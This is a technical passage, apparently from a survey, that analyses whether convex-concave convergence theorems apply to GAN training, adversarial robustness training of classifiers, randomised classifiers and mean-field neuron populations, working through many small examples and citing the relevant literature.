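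This example is an easy case because its payoff had no negative curvature. In general, if the curvature in $x$ can be as low as $-m$, weight decay has to exceed $m$, and only the excess $\lambda-m$ contributes to $\alpha$. In the Dirac-GAN with the original loss, the curvature at $x=0$ is $\lambda-y^2/4$, so no $\lambda$ makes it positive for every $y$. If the discriminator's weight $y$ stays within $[-B,B]$, $\lambda$ has to exceed $B^2/4$.

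For networks with several units, the penalised payoff is still symmetric in the units, so once it is strongly convex, the best response has identical units. Weight decay strong enough to satisfy the assumption therefore stops the units of the best network from specialising. Noise doesn't change this much, because the regularised equilibrium is unique and so also symmetric. The units of a sampled network then differ only through random spread around a centre where they are all identical.

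A two-weight loss from *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) gives a sense of the price:

$$\log\!\Big(1+\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-3)^2+\tfrac12(w_1w_2-2)^2\Big).$$

Its minimisers are $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, both with loss 0. At $w_1=w_2=2.2$, the curvature along the diagonal is about −0.82, so a penalty $\frac\lambda2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ can make the loss convex only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.82. At that strength, the penalised loss has its minimiser near $(1.2,1.2)$, where the original loss is 0.32. The penalty has made the two weights equal, and no pair of equal weights brings the original loss to 0.

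### Curvature in trained GANs

A GAN could violate the assumption in remote parts of parameter space and still have the right curvature where training ends. To check this, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs on a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They used the original GAN's alternative generator loss and a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. At the best-performing parameters of each run, they computed the largest eigenvalues, in absolute value, of each player's matrix of second derivatives. They did the same for the Jacobian, the derivative of the players' joint velocity, whose eigenvalues show whether descent-ascent converges nearby.

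The gradients at these points were small, and most of the points were stable under joint training. But in every case the generator's matrix had significant negative eigenvalues. The generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, so it could have lowered that loss with the discriminator held fixed. With the alternative loss on the photographs, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. For the Wasserstein loss, the generator's loss equals the payoff up to a term that doesn't involve $x$, so a single negative eigenvalue shows that the payoff isn't convex in $x$. The measurement also fits Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment, in which generators moved away quickly once the discriminator was frozen.

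Berard and colleagues also found large imaginary parts in the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, so the players rotate around the points where they settle. With the alternative loss, the eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, so there was much rotation and little attraction toward those points. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, had already attributed slow GAN training to such eigenvalues. Ordinary gradient descent was unstable in the mixture experiment, so Berard and colleagues had to use a lookahead method.

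It may seem odd that training can settle where one player would rather leave. The Dirac-GAN can reproduce this if its payoff curves slightly the wrong way:

$$V(x,y)=-\frac\varepsilon2x^2+xy-\frac\gamma2y^2.$$

Descent-ascent converges to the origin if $\varepsilon<\gamma$ and $\varepsilon\gamma<1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the distance to the origin shrinks like $e^{-0.45t}$. The origin is not an equilibrium, because with $y$ fixed at 0, moving the generator's parameter in either direction would lower the generator's loss. But when that parameter moves, the discriminator's parameter also changes, which pushes the generator's back towards the origin. Berard and colleagues call this dynamic stability and compare it to a ball trapped at the centre of a rotating saddle.

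A population would not stay at such a point. Apart from the noise, the difference $\delta$ between two nearby generators that face the same discriminators obeys

$$\dot\delta=-\nabla^2\bar V_\nu\,\delta,$$

so it grows in every direction of negative curvature. The discriminators can hold a single generator in place because they react to every move it makes. They respond only to the average of a population, and two generators that drift apart in opposite directions leave the average where it was. In the example above, the mean converges to the origin while the spread grows at least like $e^{0.1t}$. If the saddles that Berard and colleagues measured are typical, a population of generators that starts near a well-trained GAN will therefore spread out from it. It might find something better, but the performance of the single GAN is no evidence for that.

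### Stability close to the equilibrium

Training that starts near an equilibrium can converge to it even if the payoff isn't convex-concave. Nagarajan and Kolter consider the equilibrium that training is meant to reach, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator outputs zero on and around the data. Every nearby generator gets the same payoff against this discriminator, so for any architecture, the payoff has zero curvature in the generator's parameters at this equilibrium and isn't strongly convex there.

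With the generator's parameters first, the Jacobian at this point is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-B^\top\\B&-Q\end{pmatrix}.$$

$Q$ is the discriminator's curvature, and $B$ describes how a change in the generator alters the discriminator's gradient. If $Q$ is positive definite and $B$ maps no nonzero vector to zero, every eigenvalue has a negative real part. For an eigenvector $(p,q)$ of unit length, the real part of the eigenvalue is $-q^*Qq$, where $q^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $q$. This is negative unless $q=0$, which is impossible because it would imply $Bp=0$ and hence $p=0$. The penalised Dirac-GAN is the case $B=1$, $Q=\gamma$.

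With the original loss, $Q$ is half the average of $\nabla_yD\,\nabla_yD^\top$ over the data. In the Dirac-GAN this is half the mean square of the data, which is zero, so the discriminator has no curvature and the players cycle. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the real and generated points makes it $\sigma^2/2$. Mescheder and colleagues show that the eigenvalues then become

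$$-\frac{\sigma^2}4\pm\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^4}{16}-\frac14},$$

and training converges locally. This noise is different from the noise in Langevin dynamics. Noise in the images gives the discriminator curvature, while noise in the parameters leaves the $xy$ game circling. The Wasserstein loss has $f''=0$, so $Q$ vanishes whatever the data, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that its players can cycle forever.

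Their stability theorem also covers the generator loss used in practice, which has the same Jacobian at the equilibrium. But it assumes that all nearby generators produce points in the same region as the data, which is doubtful for images because they may fill only a thin surface in pixel space. Mescheder and colleagues removed this assumption by adding a gradient penalty on either real images ($R_1$) or generated ones ($R_2$). With small enough steps, training that starts close enough to the equilibrium then converges at a linear rate to a set of equivalent parameters rather than to one point. The generator must still be able to reproduce the data distribution exactly.

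Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues built on this result for R3GAN, which compares well with older GANs on image benchmarks. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), they use a relativistic loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi,s}\big[f\big(D_y(G_x(\xi))-D_y(s)\big)\big],\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

The discriminator maximises $V$ minus both penalties, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the generator minimises $V$. The generator's objective omits both penalties, even though $R_2$ depends on the generated images, so the two players don't share one payoff. Comparing pairs of images is meant to keep the generator from dropping parts of the data. With the original loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single decision boundary.

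The relativistic loss adds no curvature for the generator. On the Dirac-GAN, it differs from the original loss only by a constant, so the players circle in the same way. With $R_1$ or $R_2$, Huang and colleagues prove local convergence under nearly the same assumptions as Mescheder and colleagues, and the generator's block of the Jacobian is again zero. (Their printed eigenvalues for the penalised Dirac-GAN omit the square on $f'(0)$, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

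In theory $R_1$ alone is enough for the local guarantee, but it didn't stabilize training in Huang and colleagues' experiments. When they trained small networks on stacked images of digits, runs with only $R_1$ diverged early with either loss, and varying the relativistic loss's penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. Adding $R_2$ made training stable. They point out that the players are very unlikely to be near the equilibrium early in training. A penalty on real images then does little to control the discriminator's slope on generated ones, and that slope exploded.

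A different line of work gets guarantees from a random start instead. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, study games between two-layer networks $F$ and $G$ with payoff

$$I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G),$$

where $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex in the networks' outputs and $I_2$ is bilinear in them. The payoff is not convex-concave in the weights, but with wide networks and Gaussian initialisation it very probably satisfies a PL inequality for each player near the starting point. Such inequalities don't stop simultaneous descent-ascent from cycling, as Mourrat's counterexample showed. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use alternating steps and prove that the weights stay in the region where the inequalities hold, so the duality gap goes to zero exponentially.

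The required width grows like $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about $3\times10^{11}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The form of the payoff is a more basic obstacle. A GAN's discriminator takes the generator's output as its input, and this interaction is bilinear in the two networks' outputs only in special cases, such as when the discriminator is linear in the image.

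## Is the assumption ever met when a model is trained against perturbed inputs?

One simple linear model meets the assumption, but it makes the same decisions as it would without an adversary, and deep networks don't meet the assumption. Robust training is still easier to analyse than a GAN, because the adversary changes the inputs instead of training a second network. Penalizing large changes can make the adversary's side of the payoff strongly concave, but it doesn't help with the learner's side.

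### One perturbation per example

In robust training, $V$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples, and the adversary's variable $y$ contains one perturbation $\delta_i$ for each input $s_i$. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $y$ has 47 million entries, but when the classifier is fixed, the adversary's problem splits into $n$ small, separate problems.

The factor $1/n$ in the average is a problem for entropy regularisation because it raises the effective temperature of each attack. If both players have temperature $\tau$, the Gibbs formula makes the density of $\delta_i$ proportional to $\exp(\bar{\ell}_i(\delta_i)/(n\tau))$, where $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the loss on example $i$ averaged over the learner's population. The effective temperature is therefore $n\tau$, which is 0.06 with 60,000 examples and $\tau=10^{-6}$. The remedy is to give the adversary a lower temperature.

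Standard training code updates the players in turn rather than simultaneously. For each batch, it starts at or near the clean inputs, takes perhaps ten ascent steps on the perturbations, and then updates the classifier once. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, shifts every pixel by the largest allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a single step of the same maximisation.

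If the loop finds the worst perturbation and that perturbation is unique, the learner descends a single function, its worst-case loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient of the loss at the perturbed inputs. The players can't cycle because the worst-case loss keeps decreasing.

Taking ten ascent steps per learner step resembles two-speed dynamics with a ratio of ten. But in two-speed dynamics the perturbations persist and receive noise, while the inner loop of ascent steps discards them and starts again after each learner step. The inner loop can also stop at a local maximum of the loss that is lower than the global one. Noise eventually moves perturbations away from such maxima, but Lu's theorem then requires a speed ratio that grows exponentially in $R/\tau$, where $R$ is the range of the payoff.

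The theorem of Cai and colleagues lets both players choose from all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, whereas robust training usually limits each perturbation to a small ball or cube. Plain descent-ascent still contracts under this limit if the payoff has the right curvature, because projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. But the loss often has the wrong curvature. With a linear score and the usual cross-entropy loss, for example, it is convex in the perturbation rather than concave, so the attacker's best choice lies on the boundary. In this case one signed step finds that choice exactly, so the inner problem is easy even though the assumption fails.

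### A linear classifier that qualifies

Let $x$ be a vector of weights, let the labels $c_i$ be $\pm1$, and let the classifier answer with the sign of $x\cdot s$. Take the linear loss $-c\,x\cdot s$, and add weight decay and a quadratic penalty on the perturbations:

$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(-c_i\,x\cdot(s_i+\delta_i)-\frac\gamma2\|\delta_i\|^2\Big)+\frac\lambda2\|x\|^2.$$

As written, the adversary's curvature is only $\gamma/n$. Measuring each perturbation in units of $\sqrt n$ removes the $n$, and is equivalent to letting the adversary move $n$ times as fast. The payoff then meets the assumption with

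$$\alpha=\min(\lambda,\gamma),\qquad L=\frac{|\lambda-\gamma|}2+\sqrt{\frac{(\lambda+\gamma)^2}4+1},$$

for any number of examples.

The equilibrium without entropy has a closed form. Let $m$ be the average of $c_is_i$. The attacker's best response is $\delta_i=-c_ix/\gamma$, and the learner's equilibrium weights are

$$x^*=\frac{m}{\lambda+1/\gamma}.$$

Without an attacker, the learned weight vector would be $m/\lambda$. The attacker has the same effect as extra weight decay of strength $1/\gamma$. It shortens the vector without changing its direction, so the classifications stay the same.

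In the same example, the inner loop reduces the number of learner steps needed. At $\lambda=\gamma=0.1$, the players' iterates rotate around the equilibrium under plain descent-ascent, which needs about 460 steps at its best step size to cut the distance to equilibrium tenfold. If the attacker is always at its best response, one learner step of size $1/(\lambda+1/\gamma)$ reaches $x^*$ exactly.

A hard limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel does change the classifier. The attacker then adds $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and the learner's best weight for pixel $j$ is

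$$x_j=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(m_j)\max(|m_j|-\varepsilon,\,0)}{\lambda}.$$

The learner ignores every pixel whose average signal is weaker than the attack. This kind of robustness is more useful, but the assumption fails here because the payoff is linear in the perturbations.

### Squared error and deep networks

Replacing the linear loss with squared error is enough to break the assumption. For one example with a numerical target $c$, let

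$$V=\frac12\big(x\cdot(s+\delta)-c\big)^2-\frac\gamma2\|\delta\|^2.$$

The second derivative in $\delta$ is $xx^\top-\gamma I$, which is negative definite only if $\|x\|^2<\gamma$. With larger weights, the attacker gains without limit by moving far enough along $x$. The mixed second derivatives are

$$\big(x\cdot(s+\delta)-c\big)I+(s+\delta)x^\top,$$

and they grow without bound as $x$ or $\delta$ grows, so no finite smoothness constant $L$ exists.

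The learner's problem remains easy all the same. For $\|x\|^2<\gamma$, maximising over $\delta$ gives a worst-case loss of

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-\|x\|^2}\cdot\frac{(x\cdot s-c)^2}{2}.$$

This is convex in $x$ because it is a maximum of functions convex in $x$. It also rises steeply as $\|x\|^2$ approaches $\gamma$, which helps keep the learner in the region where the attacker's problem is concave.

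Suppose there is one weight, with $s=1$, $c=2$ and $\gamma=1$. An exact fit needs $x=2$, but then $x^2=4$ exceeds $\gamma$. The equilibrium is instead $x=\frac12$ and $\delta=-1$, where the attacker moves the input to zero. Against that attack every $x$ gives the learner the same payoff, so the payoff has no curvature in $x$. With $\gamma$ above 4, the exact fit is an equilibrium and the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

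For a deep network, no penalty on perturbations can make the assumption hold on the learner's side, because the penalty doesn't depend on $x$. Swapping two hidden units still leaves the payoff unchanged, as in a GAN's generator. The assumption also fails for networks with one unit per layer, which have no units to swap. For example, with the score $x_1x_2s$ and squared error, the curvature at $x_1=x_2=0$ is $-|c(s+\delta)|$ in one direction. Weight decay would have to exceed $|c(s+\delta)|$, which has no upper limit if the perturbation is unbounded.

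Training without an adversary would remove the game, and for some networks ordinary training still approaches a robust solution. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that this convergence is almost always extremely slow in the setting it studies. The distance to the best robustness margin shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps of gradient descent, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

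### Making large perturbations expensive

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the adversary's problem strongly concave on purpose. They replaced the hard limit on each perturbation with a price, so that the learner minimises the average of

$$\phi_\gamma(x;s)=\max_\delta\Big(\ell(x;\,s+\delta,\,c)-\frac\gamma2\|\delta\|^2\Big).$$

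If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input, the loss has upward curvature of at most $L$. The penalty has downward curvature $\gamma$, so when $\gamma>L$ the expression in brackets is strongly concave with constant $\gamma-L$, and gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation quickly. The condition on the gradient requires a smooth network. Sinha and colleagues show that finding worst-case perturbations is NP-hard for networks with rectified linear units, so they recommend smooth activations.

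The learner's problem stays non-convex, so the guarantee is weaker. After $T$ steps, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss is of order $1/\sqrt T$, plus a fixed error from solving the inner problem inexactly. Apart from that error, halving the gradient's length takes 16 times as many steps. A small gradient means the learner is near a stationary point, which need not be a minimum, let alone an equilibrium.

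Strong concavity also limits the attack. If the loss has slope $g$ at the clean input, the worst perturbation has length at most $g/(\gamma-L)$. Lowering $\gamma$ towards $L$ permits larger attacks but weakens the guarantee. If $L$ bounds all the second derivatives, the smoothness constant of the learner's problem is $L+L^2/(\gamma-L)$. This constant is $2L$ at $\gamma=2L$ and $11L$ at $\gamma=1.1L$, and the number of steps grows in proportion to it. Below $\gamma=L$ the method becomes a heuristic, like ordinary adversarial training.

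Sinha and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, using a penalty for which the adversary's problem was strongly concave on 98% of the training images. The network was at least 99% accurate on clean images. It was more robust to small attacks than networks trained with the other methods they tried, but less robust to large ones.

The method also gives a certificate that doesn't depend on training having converged. Let $\rho$ be the attacker's budget, measured as the average of $\frac12\|\delta\|^2$ over the data. An attack within the budget pays at most $\gamma\rho$ in penalties, so for any weights $x$ its expected loss is at most

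$$\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma(x;s)].$$

An estimate from training data needs an additional term for sampling error, and Sinha and colleagues say this term may be too large for security-critical use. Computing $\phi_\gamma$ reliably also requires the inner problem to be concave. Still, one can bound the damage from small attacks without finding an equilibrium.

### Do randomised classifiers do better?

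A mixed strategy for the learner is a randomised classifier, which draws one network from a distribution each time it receives an input. A mixed strategy for the attacker draws a random perturbation. The attacker must choose its perturbation without knowing which network the classifier will draw.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that two-class games have no pure equilibrium if the attacker incurs a small penalty for its attacks. Such an attacker moves only the points it can push to or over the decision boundary. This clears one class out of a strip next to the boundary, so the learner does better by relabelling the strip, which then changes the attacker's best attack. They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better against this attacker.

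Without the penalty, the mixed game still has an equilibrium, at least approximately. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the game has the same value whichever player moves first, for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. The paper shows the benefit of randomising with an example on a line. Half the data have label −1 and lie at 0, and the other half have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −½, and another only to the right of ½. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss lowers the error under attack to ¾.

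However, a classifier that always answers −1 has an error of only ½ in this example. The coin toss looks good because the comparison leaves that classifier out.

The same thing happens in every two-class problem where the attacker's perturbations have a hard limit and no penalty within it. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier answers +1 on input $s$. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h_t$ be the deterministic classifier that answers +1 when $p(s)>t$. On an example with label +1, the attacker pushes $p$ down to its lowest reachable value $p_{\min}$, so the randomised classifier errs with probability $1-p_{\min}$. The classifier $h_t$ errs under attack if $t\ge p_{\min}$, which holds for a fraction $1-p_{\min}$ of all thresholds. The same argument works for label −1. The error under attack, averaged over thresholds, therefore equals the randomised classifier's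 error, so at least one $h_t$ has an error no higher than this average. In the example, thresholds below ½ give an error of 1 and the others give ½, which average to ¾.

This argument fails if attacks carry a penalty. Suppose an attack incurs a penalty of 0.2 and lowers $p$ from 1 to ½ on an example with label +1. If the attacker attacks the randomised classifier, it always incurs the penalty but succeeds only half the time, for a net gain of 0.3. Against $h_t$ it attacks only when it will succeed, for an average net gain of 0.4. This is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker incurs such a penalty.

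With more than two classes, a majority vote is wrong only where the randomised classifier is wrong at least half the time, so the vote's error under attack is at most twice the randomised classifier's. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to replace a randomised classifier with a deterministic vote by fixing the random choices in advance. The vote must run many networks on each input, while the randomised classifier runs only one.

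Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two given classifiers helps. Let their errors under attack be $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Let $q$ be the fraction of examples where the attacker can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both. Mixing beats the better classifier if and only if $q>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. The best mixture is then a fair coin toss, with error

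$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-q}{2}.$$

If two classifiers each have an error of 50% and $q=10\%$, combining them lowers the error to 45%. If the second one's error is 65%, the first does better alone. In practice $q$ tends to be small, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another.

The gains in experiments are modest. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that standard attacks had made such classifiers look more robust than they were, and Dbouk and Shanbhag report that two groups independently broke Pinot and colleagues' defence. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks on the same images and gained a little over one percentage point, but training took four to twelve times as long.

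Meunier and colleagues also gave the attacker an entropy reward, which replaces the worst perturbation with a soft maximum over randomly sampled ones. Their bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{B/\tau}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\tau$ is the temperature. To offset this factor, the number of samples per example has to grow like $e^{2B/\tau}$. Even without Langevin dynamics, a low temperature therefore requires a very large number of samples, about $2\times10^{17}$ per example at $B=1$ and $\tau=0.05$.

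Randomising is also unnecessary if the loss is convex in the learner's parameters. By Jensen's inequality, a single classifier with the population's average parameters then does at least as well as the population against every attack. The games that come closest to meeting the convergence theorem's assumption are therefore those where a population of classifiers has no advantage over a single one.

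### Populations of attacks

In *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2023) give each training example several attacked copies and treat the learner, a two-layer network, as a population of hidden neurons. Each attacked copy and each neuron has a weight as well as a position, as in the noiseless reweighting method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues. The attacker is penalized for the squared distance it moves the data.

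If the domains are bounded and the payoff is convex-concave in the linear sense, the theorem guarantees that the time-averaged populations eventually have a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$, for any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$. Both populations must start out covering their whole domains, and the particles' movement must die out over time. These conditions imply that no particle travels further than $\varepsilon/(16K)$ in total, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the payoff and its derivatives. The populations therefore change almost entirely through their weights, so good attacks and good neurons have to be present from the start.

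If perturbations are penalized heavily enough and the learner updates slowly enough, the attacker's copies no longer have to cover their domain and can start anywhere, including at the clean data. The learner's neurons still have to cover theirs, which again takes exponentially many neurons in high dimension.

*Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a single classifier against an adversary that chooses a map $T$ moving each input $s$ to $T(s)$, with a penalty of $\frac\gamma2\|T(s)-s\|^2$. (The paper's $\gamma$ is the inverse of the one here.) Both players take one gradient step at a time, with no inner loop. The theorem requires the adversary's problem on each example to satisfy a PL inequality with constant $\mu$, which allows larger perturbations than strong concavity does. With $\kappa=(L+\gamma)/\mu$, the learner's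 step must be smaller than the adversary's by a factor of order $\kappa^2$. The players then reach a point where the learner's gradient is at most $\varepsilon$ in order $\kappa^2(L+\gamma)/\varepsilon^2$ steps, though this is again only a stationary point.

In a test on 200 two-dimensional points with $\gamma=2$, the single loop needed 751 evaluations of the attacker's gradient, and a version with an inner loop needed 1,078 to reach the same solution. In further runs on this problem, Cheng and colleagues found that the learner's matrix of second derivatives was positive definite everywhere they checked, and that both gradients shrank exponentially. They suggest that the problem is nearly strongly convex-strongly concave, at least locally. Their learner is a linear score passed through one nonlinear function, so it has no hidden units to swap.

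Cheng and colleagues also train a second network to imitate $T$, so that it can produce worst-case versions of inputs outside the training set. They tested this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, perturbing a compressed representation of each image instead of its pixels. The gradients fell steadily even with equal step sizes for both players, and the trained network gradually deformed test images towards other classes. The network could be useful for stress-testing a classifier, whether or not the two players have reached an equilibrium.

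## Does describing networks as distributions supply the missing convexity?

Describing networks as distributions supplies linear convexity in many cases, but not the displacement convexity that the convergence theorem of Cai and colleagues relies on. How much convexity it supplies depends on what a particle represents.

### Populations of networks and populations of neurons

If each particle is a whole network, each player plays a mixture of networks, and the payoff is bilinear in the two mixtures, as in the lifted game. Lu and Monmarché work in this setting.

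The same mathematics can also describe a single wide network. A two-layer network with $N$ hidden neurons computes an average, which becomes an integral as $N$ grows:

$$f(s)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(s;\theta_i)\ \longrightarrow\ f_\nu(s)=\int\phi(s;\theta)\,d\nu(\theta).$$

Here $\theta_i$ holds the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $i$. A particle is now a neuron, the number of particles is the network's width, and the player is one deterministic network. Wang and Chizat note that this use of particles motivated the convergence results for one-player mean-field Langevin dynamics.

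Particles are much smaller in this model because each one is a neuron rather than a whole network. With 784-pixel images, a neuron has 786 parameters including its bias, while a network of 1,000 such neurons has 786,000. Swapping two neurons also leaves the distribution $\nu$ unchanged, so the symmetry that ruled out strict convexity in the weights does not rule it out in $\nu$.

The output $f_\nu$ is linear in $\nu$, so averaging the densities of two networks averages their outputs. Any payoff that is convex in the network's output is therefore linearly convex in $\nu$, and likewise for concave payoffs. The original GAN's payoff is linearly concave in the discriminator's distribution, because $\log D$ and $\log(1-D)$ are both concave in the score that goes into the final sigmoid. The argument fails for networks with a second hidden layer, which applies a nonlinear function to the first layer's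 output, so the final output is no longer linear in the distribution of first-layer neurons.

### A critic with one kind of convexity

Suppose the real data are the points −2 and 2, and the generated points are −1 and 1. The critic's payoff is its mean score on the real points, minus its mean score on the generated points, minus one fifth of its mean squared score on all four. The payoff is concave in the scores. The critic consists of neurons $\phi(s;w)=\max(ws,0)$.

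If every neuron has $w=1$, the critic is $\max(s,0)$ and its payoff is 0.25. By symmetry, the payoff is also 0.25 if every neuron has $w=-1$. Averaging the two densities gives a critic with half its neurons of each kind, which computes $|s|/2$ and has a payoff of 0.375. This is consistent with linear concavity, which requires at least 0.25. If the neurons instead slide from $w=1$ to $w=-1$, they are all at $w=0$ halfway, so the critic is zero everywhere and its payoff is 0. Displacement concavity would require at least 0.25 there.

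For smooth neurons, the general formula shows where the problem comes from. Write the payoff as an average of concave functions $\ell_s(f_\nu(s))$ and move each neuron from $\theta$ to $\theta+tu(\theta)$. At $t=0$ the second derivative of the payoff is

$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\ell_s''\Big(\int u\cdot\nabla_\theta\phi\,d\nu\Big)^2\Big]+\mathbb E_s\Big[\ell_s'\int u^\top\nabla_\theta^2\phi\;u\,d\nu\Big].$$

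The first term is never positive. The second depends on how each neuron's output curves in its own weights, and the concavity of $\ell_s$ doesn't determine its sign. The second term is zero if $\phi$ is linear in $\theta$, but then the critic is only a linear model.

### Which theorems apply

Linear concavity is enough to train this kind of critic against a fixed generator. Suppose the critic has weight decay of strength $\lambda$, and that a neuron's contribution to the payoff varies by at most $B$ over all weights. The critic's Gibbs targets then satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $(\lambda/\tau)e^{-B/\tau}$, and the one-player theorem gives exponential convergence from any start. This works for any positive $\lambda$, whereas making the payoff concave in the weights themselves requires strong weight decay.

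When both players move, the theorem of Cai and colleagues doesn't apply, because it needs displacement curvature. Lu's two-speed theorem and the fading-memory theorem of Lu and Monmarché assume a bilinear payoff, so they cover a population of neurons only if the payoff is linear in the network's output, as it is for an unpenalised Wasserstein critic. Best-response flow, the averaged-gradient method of Kim and colleagues and the stochastic two-speed method of Liu and colleagues all allow payoffs that are convex-concave in the linear sense, though each has further conditions.

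For the unmodified dynamics, Wang and Chizat extend their local theorem to such payoffs, with the same rate. Linear convexity alone isn't enough for a global theorem, because the lifted double-well game is bilinear and its players can still circle forever.

### Why the generator is different

A wide generator's output is also linear in its distribution of neurons $\mu$, but that output then goes into the critic $f$. The payoff contains $-\mathbb E_\xi[f(G_\mu(\xi))]$, which is convex in $\mu$ for every such generator only if $f$ is a concave function of the image. Useful critics are rarely concave, because a concave critic that gives high scores to two different images must score their pixel-by-pixel average at least as high as the lower of the two.

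For example, suppose the noise $\xi$ and the data are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The generators $G(\xi)=\xi$ and $G(\xi)=-\xi$ both reproduce the data distribution exactly. Averaging their neuron densities averages their outputs for each $\xi$, so the resulting generator always outputs 0. Against the critic $f(s)=s^2$, the Wasserstein payoff is 0 for both original generators and 1 for the average. If the payoff were convex in the neuron density, it would be at most 0 for the average. A mixture that picks one of the two generators at random still reproduces the data distribution.

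The payoff is convex in the generated distribution, and mixing whole generators averages their distributions. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore list the GAN as a hidden convex-concave game, with the generated density as the learner's variable. That would suit a network that outputs the probability of each image, but a GAN's generator outputs the image itself. The payoff is also only linear in the density, while their main theorem requires strong convexity in each network's output.

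One could combine the two models by playing a mixture of whole generators against one wide two-layer discriminator. The payoff is then linear in the mixture and concave in the discriminator's neuron distribution, which is the structure the modified methods require. The generator side would still be a population of large networks, with all the computation needed to sample them at low temperature.

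### The linear-quadratic GAN

The smallest GAN with this problem has a linear generator and a quadratic critic. Nagarajan and Kolter use it to illustrate their local stability theorem. If the data have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the generator outputs $A\xi$ and the critic scores a point as $s^\top Ws$, the Wasserstein payoff is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(W(\Sigma-AA^\top)\big).$$

This is linear in $W$ and in the generated covariance $AA^\top$, but quadratic in the weights $A$. The generators $A$ and $-A$ produce the same distribution, and the one halfway between them produces only zeros. Describing the generator as a distribution over neurons doesn't help, because its output is linear in that distribution, so the covariance is still quadratic in it.

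Lei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs*, add a quadratic penalty on the critic. With one-dimensional data of standard deviation $a$, the payoff becomes

$$V(x,y)=(a^2-x^2)\,y-\frac{y^2}{2}.$$

The curvature in $x$ is $-2y$, so it has the wrong sign whenever the critic rewards points far from zero. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove convergence anyway. In terms of the generated variance $z=x^2$, descent-ascent follows

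$$\dot z=4zy,\qquad \dot y=a^2-z-y,$$

and their Lyapunov function is

$$H=\tfrac14\Big(z-a^2-a^2\log\frac{z}{a^2}\Big)+\tfrac12y^2,\qquad \dot H=-y^2.$$

$H$ replaces the squared distance to equilibrium and corrects for $z$ moving faster when $x$ is large. The players converge to $x=a$ or $x=-a$ from any start with $x\ne0$. If the generator starts at $x=0$, its gradient is zero and it never moves. Without the critic's penalty, $H$ stays constant and the players cycle.

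A population of whole generators also converges in this game, and noise frees the candidates that start at zero. Let $z$ now be the population's mean of $x^2$ and $y$ the critics' mean. Noise adds $2\tau$ to $\dot z$, and the same kind of Lyapunov function, centred on the new equilibrium, decreases from every start. But the generators don't gather at $a$ and $-a$. Their equilibrium distribution is a Gaussian centred at zero with variance

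$$\frac{a^2+\sqrt{a^4+2\tau}}{2}.$$

As the temperature falls, this variance approaches $a^2$, but the distribution stays Gaussian instead of concentrating at two points. The critic measures only the variance of the generated data, so without entropy, every population whose mean of $x^2$ is $a^2$ is an equilibrium. The entropy reward selects the most spread-out one, which is the Gaussian. Each generated sample is then a product of two independent Gaussian variables, so the generated data have the right variance but a fourth moment three times too large. Either of the two single generators that descent-ascent can reach would reproduce the data exactly.

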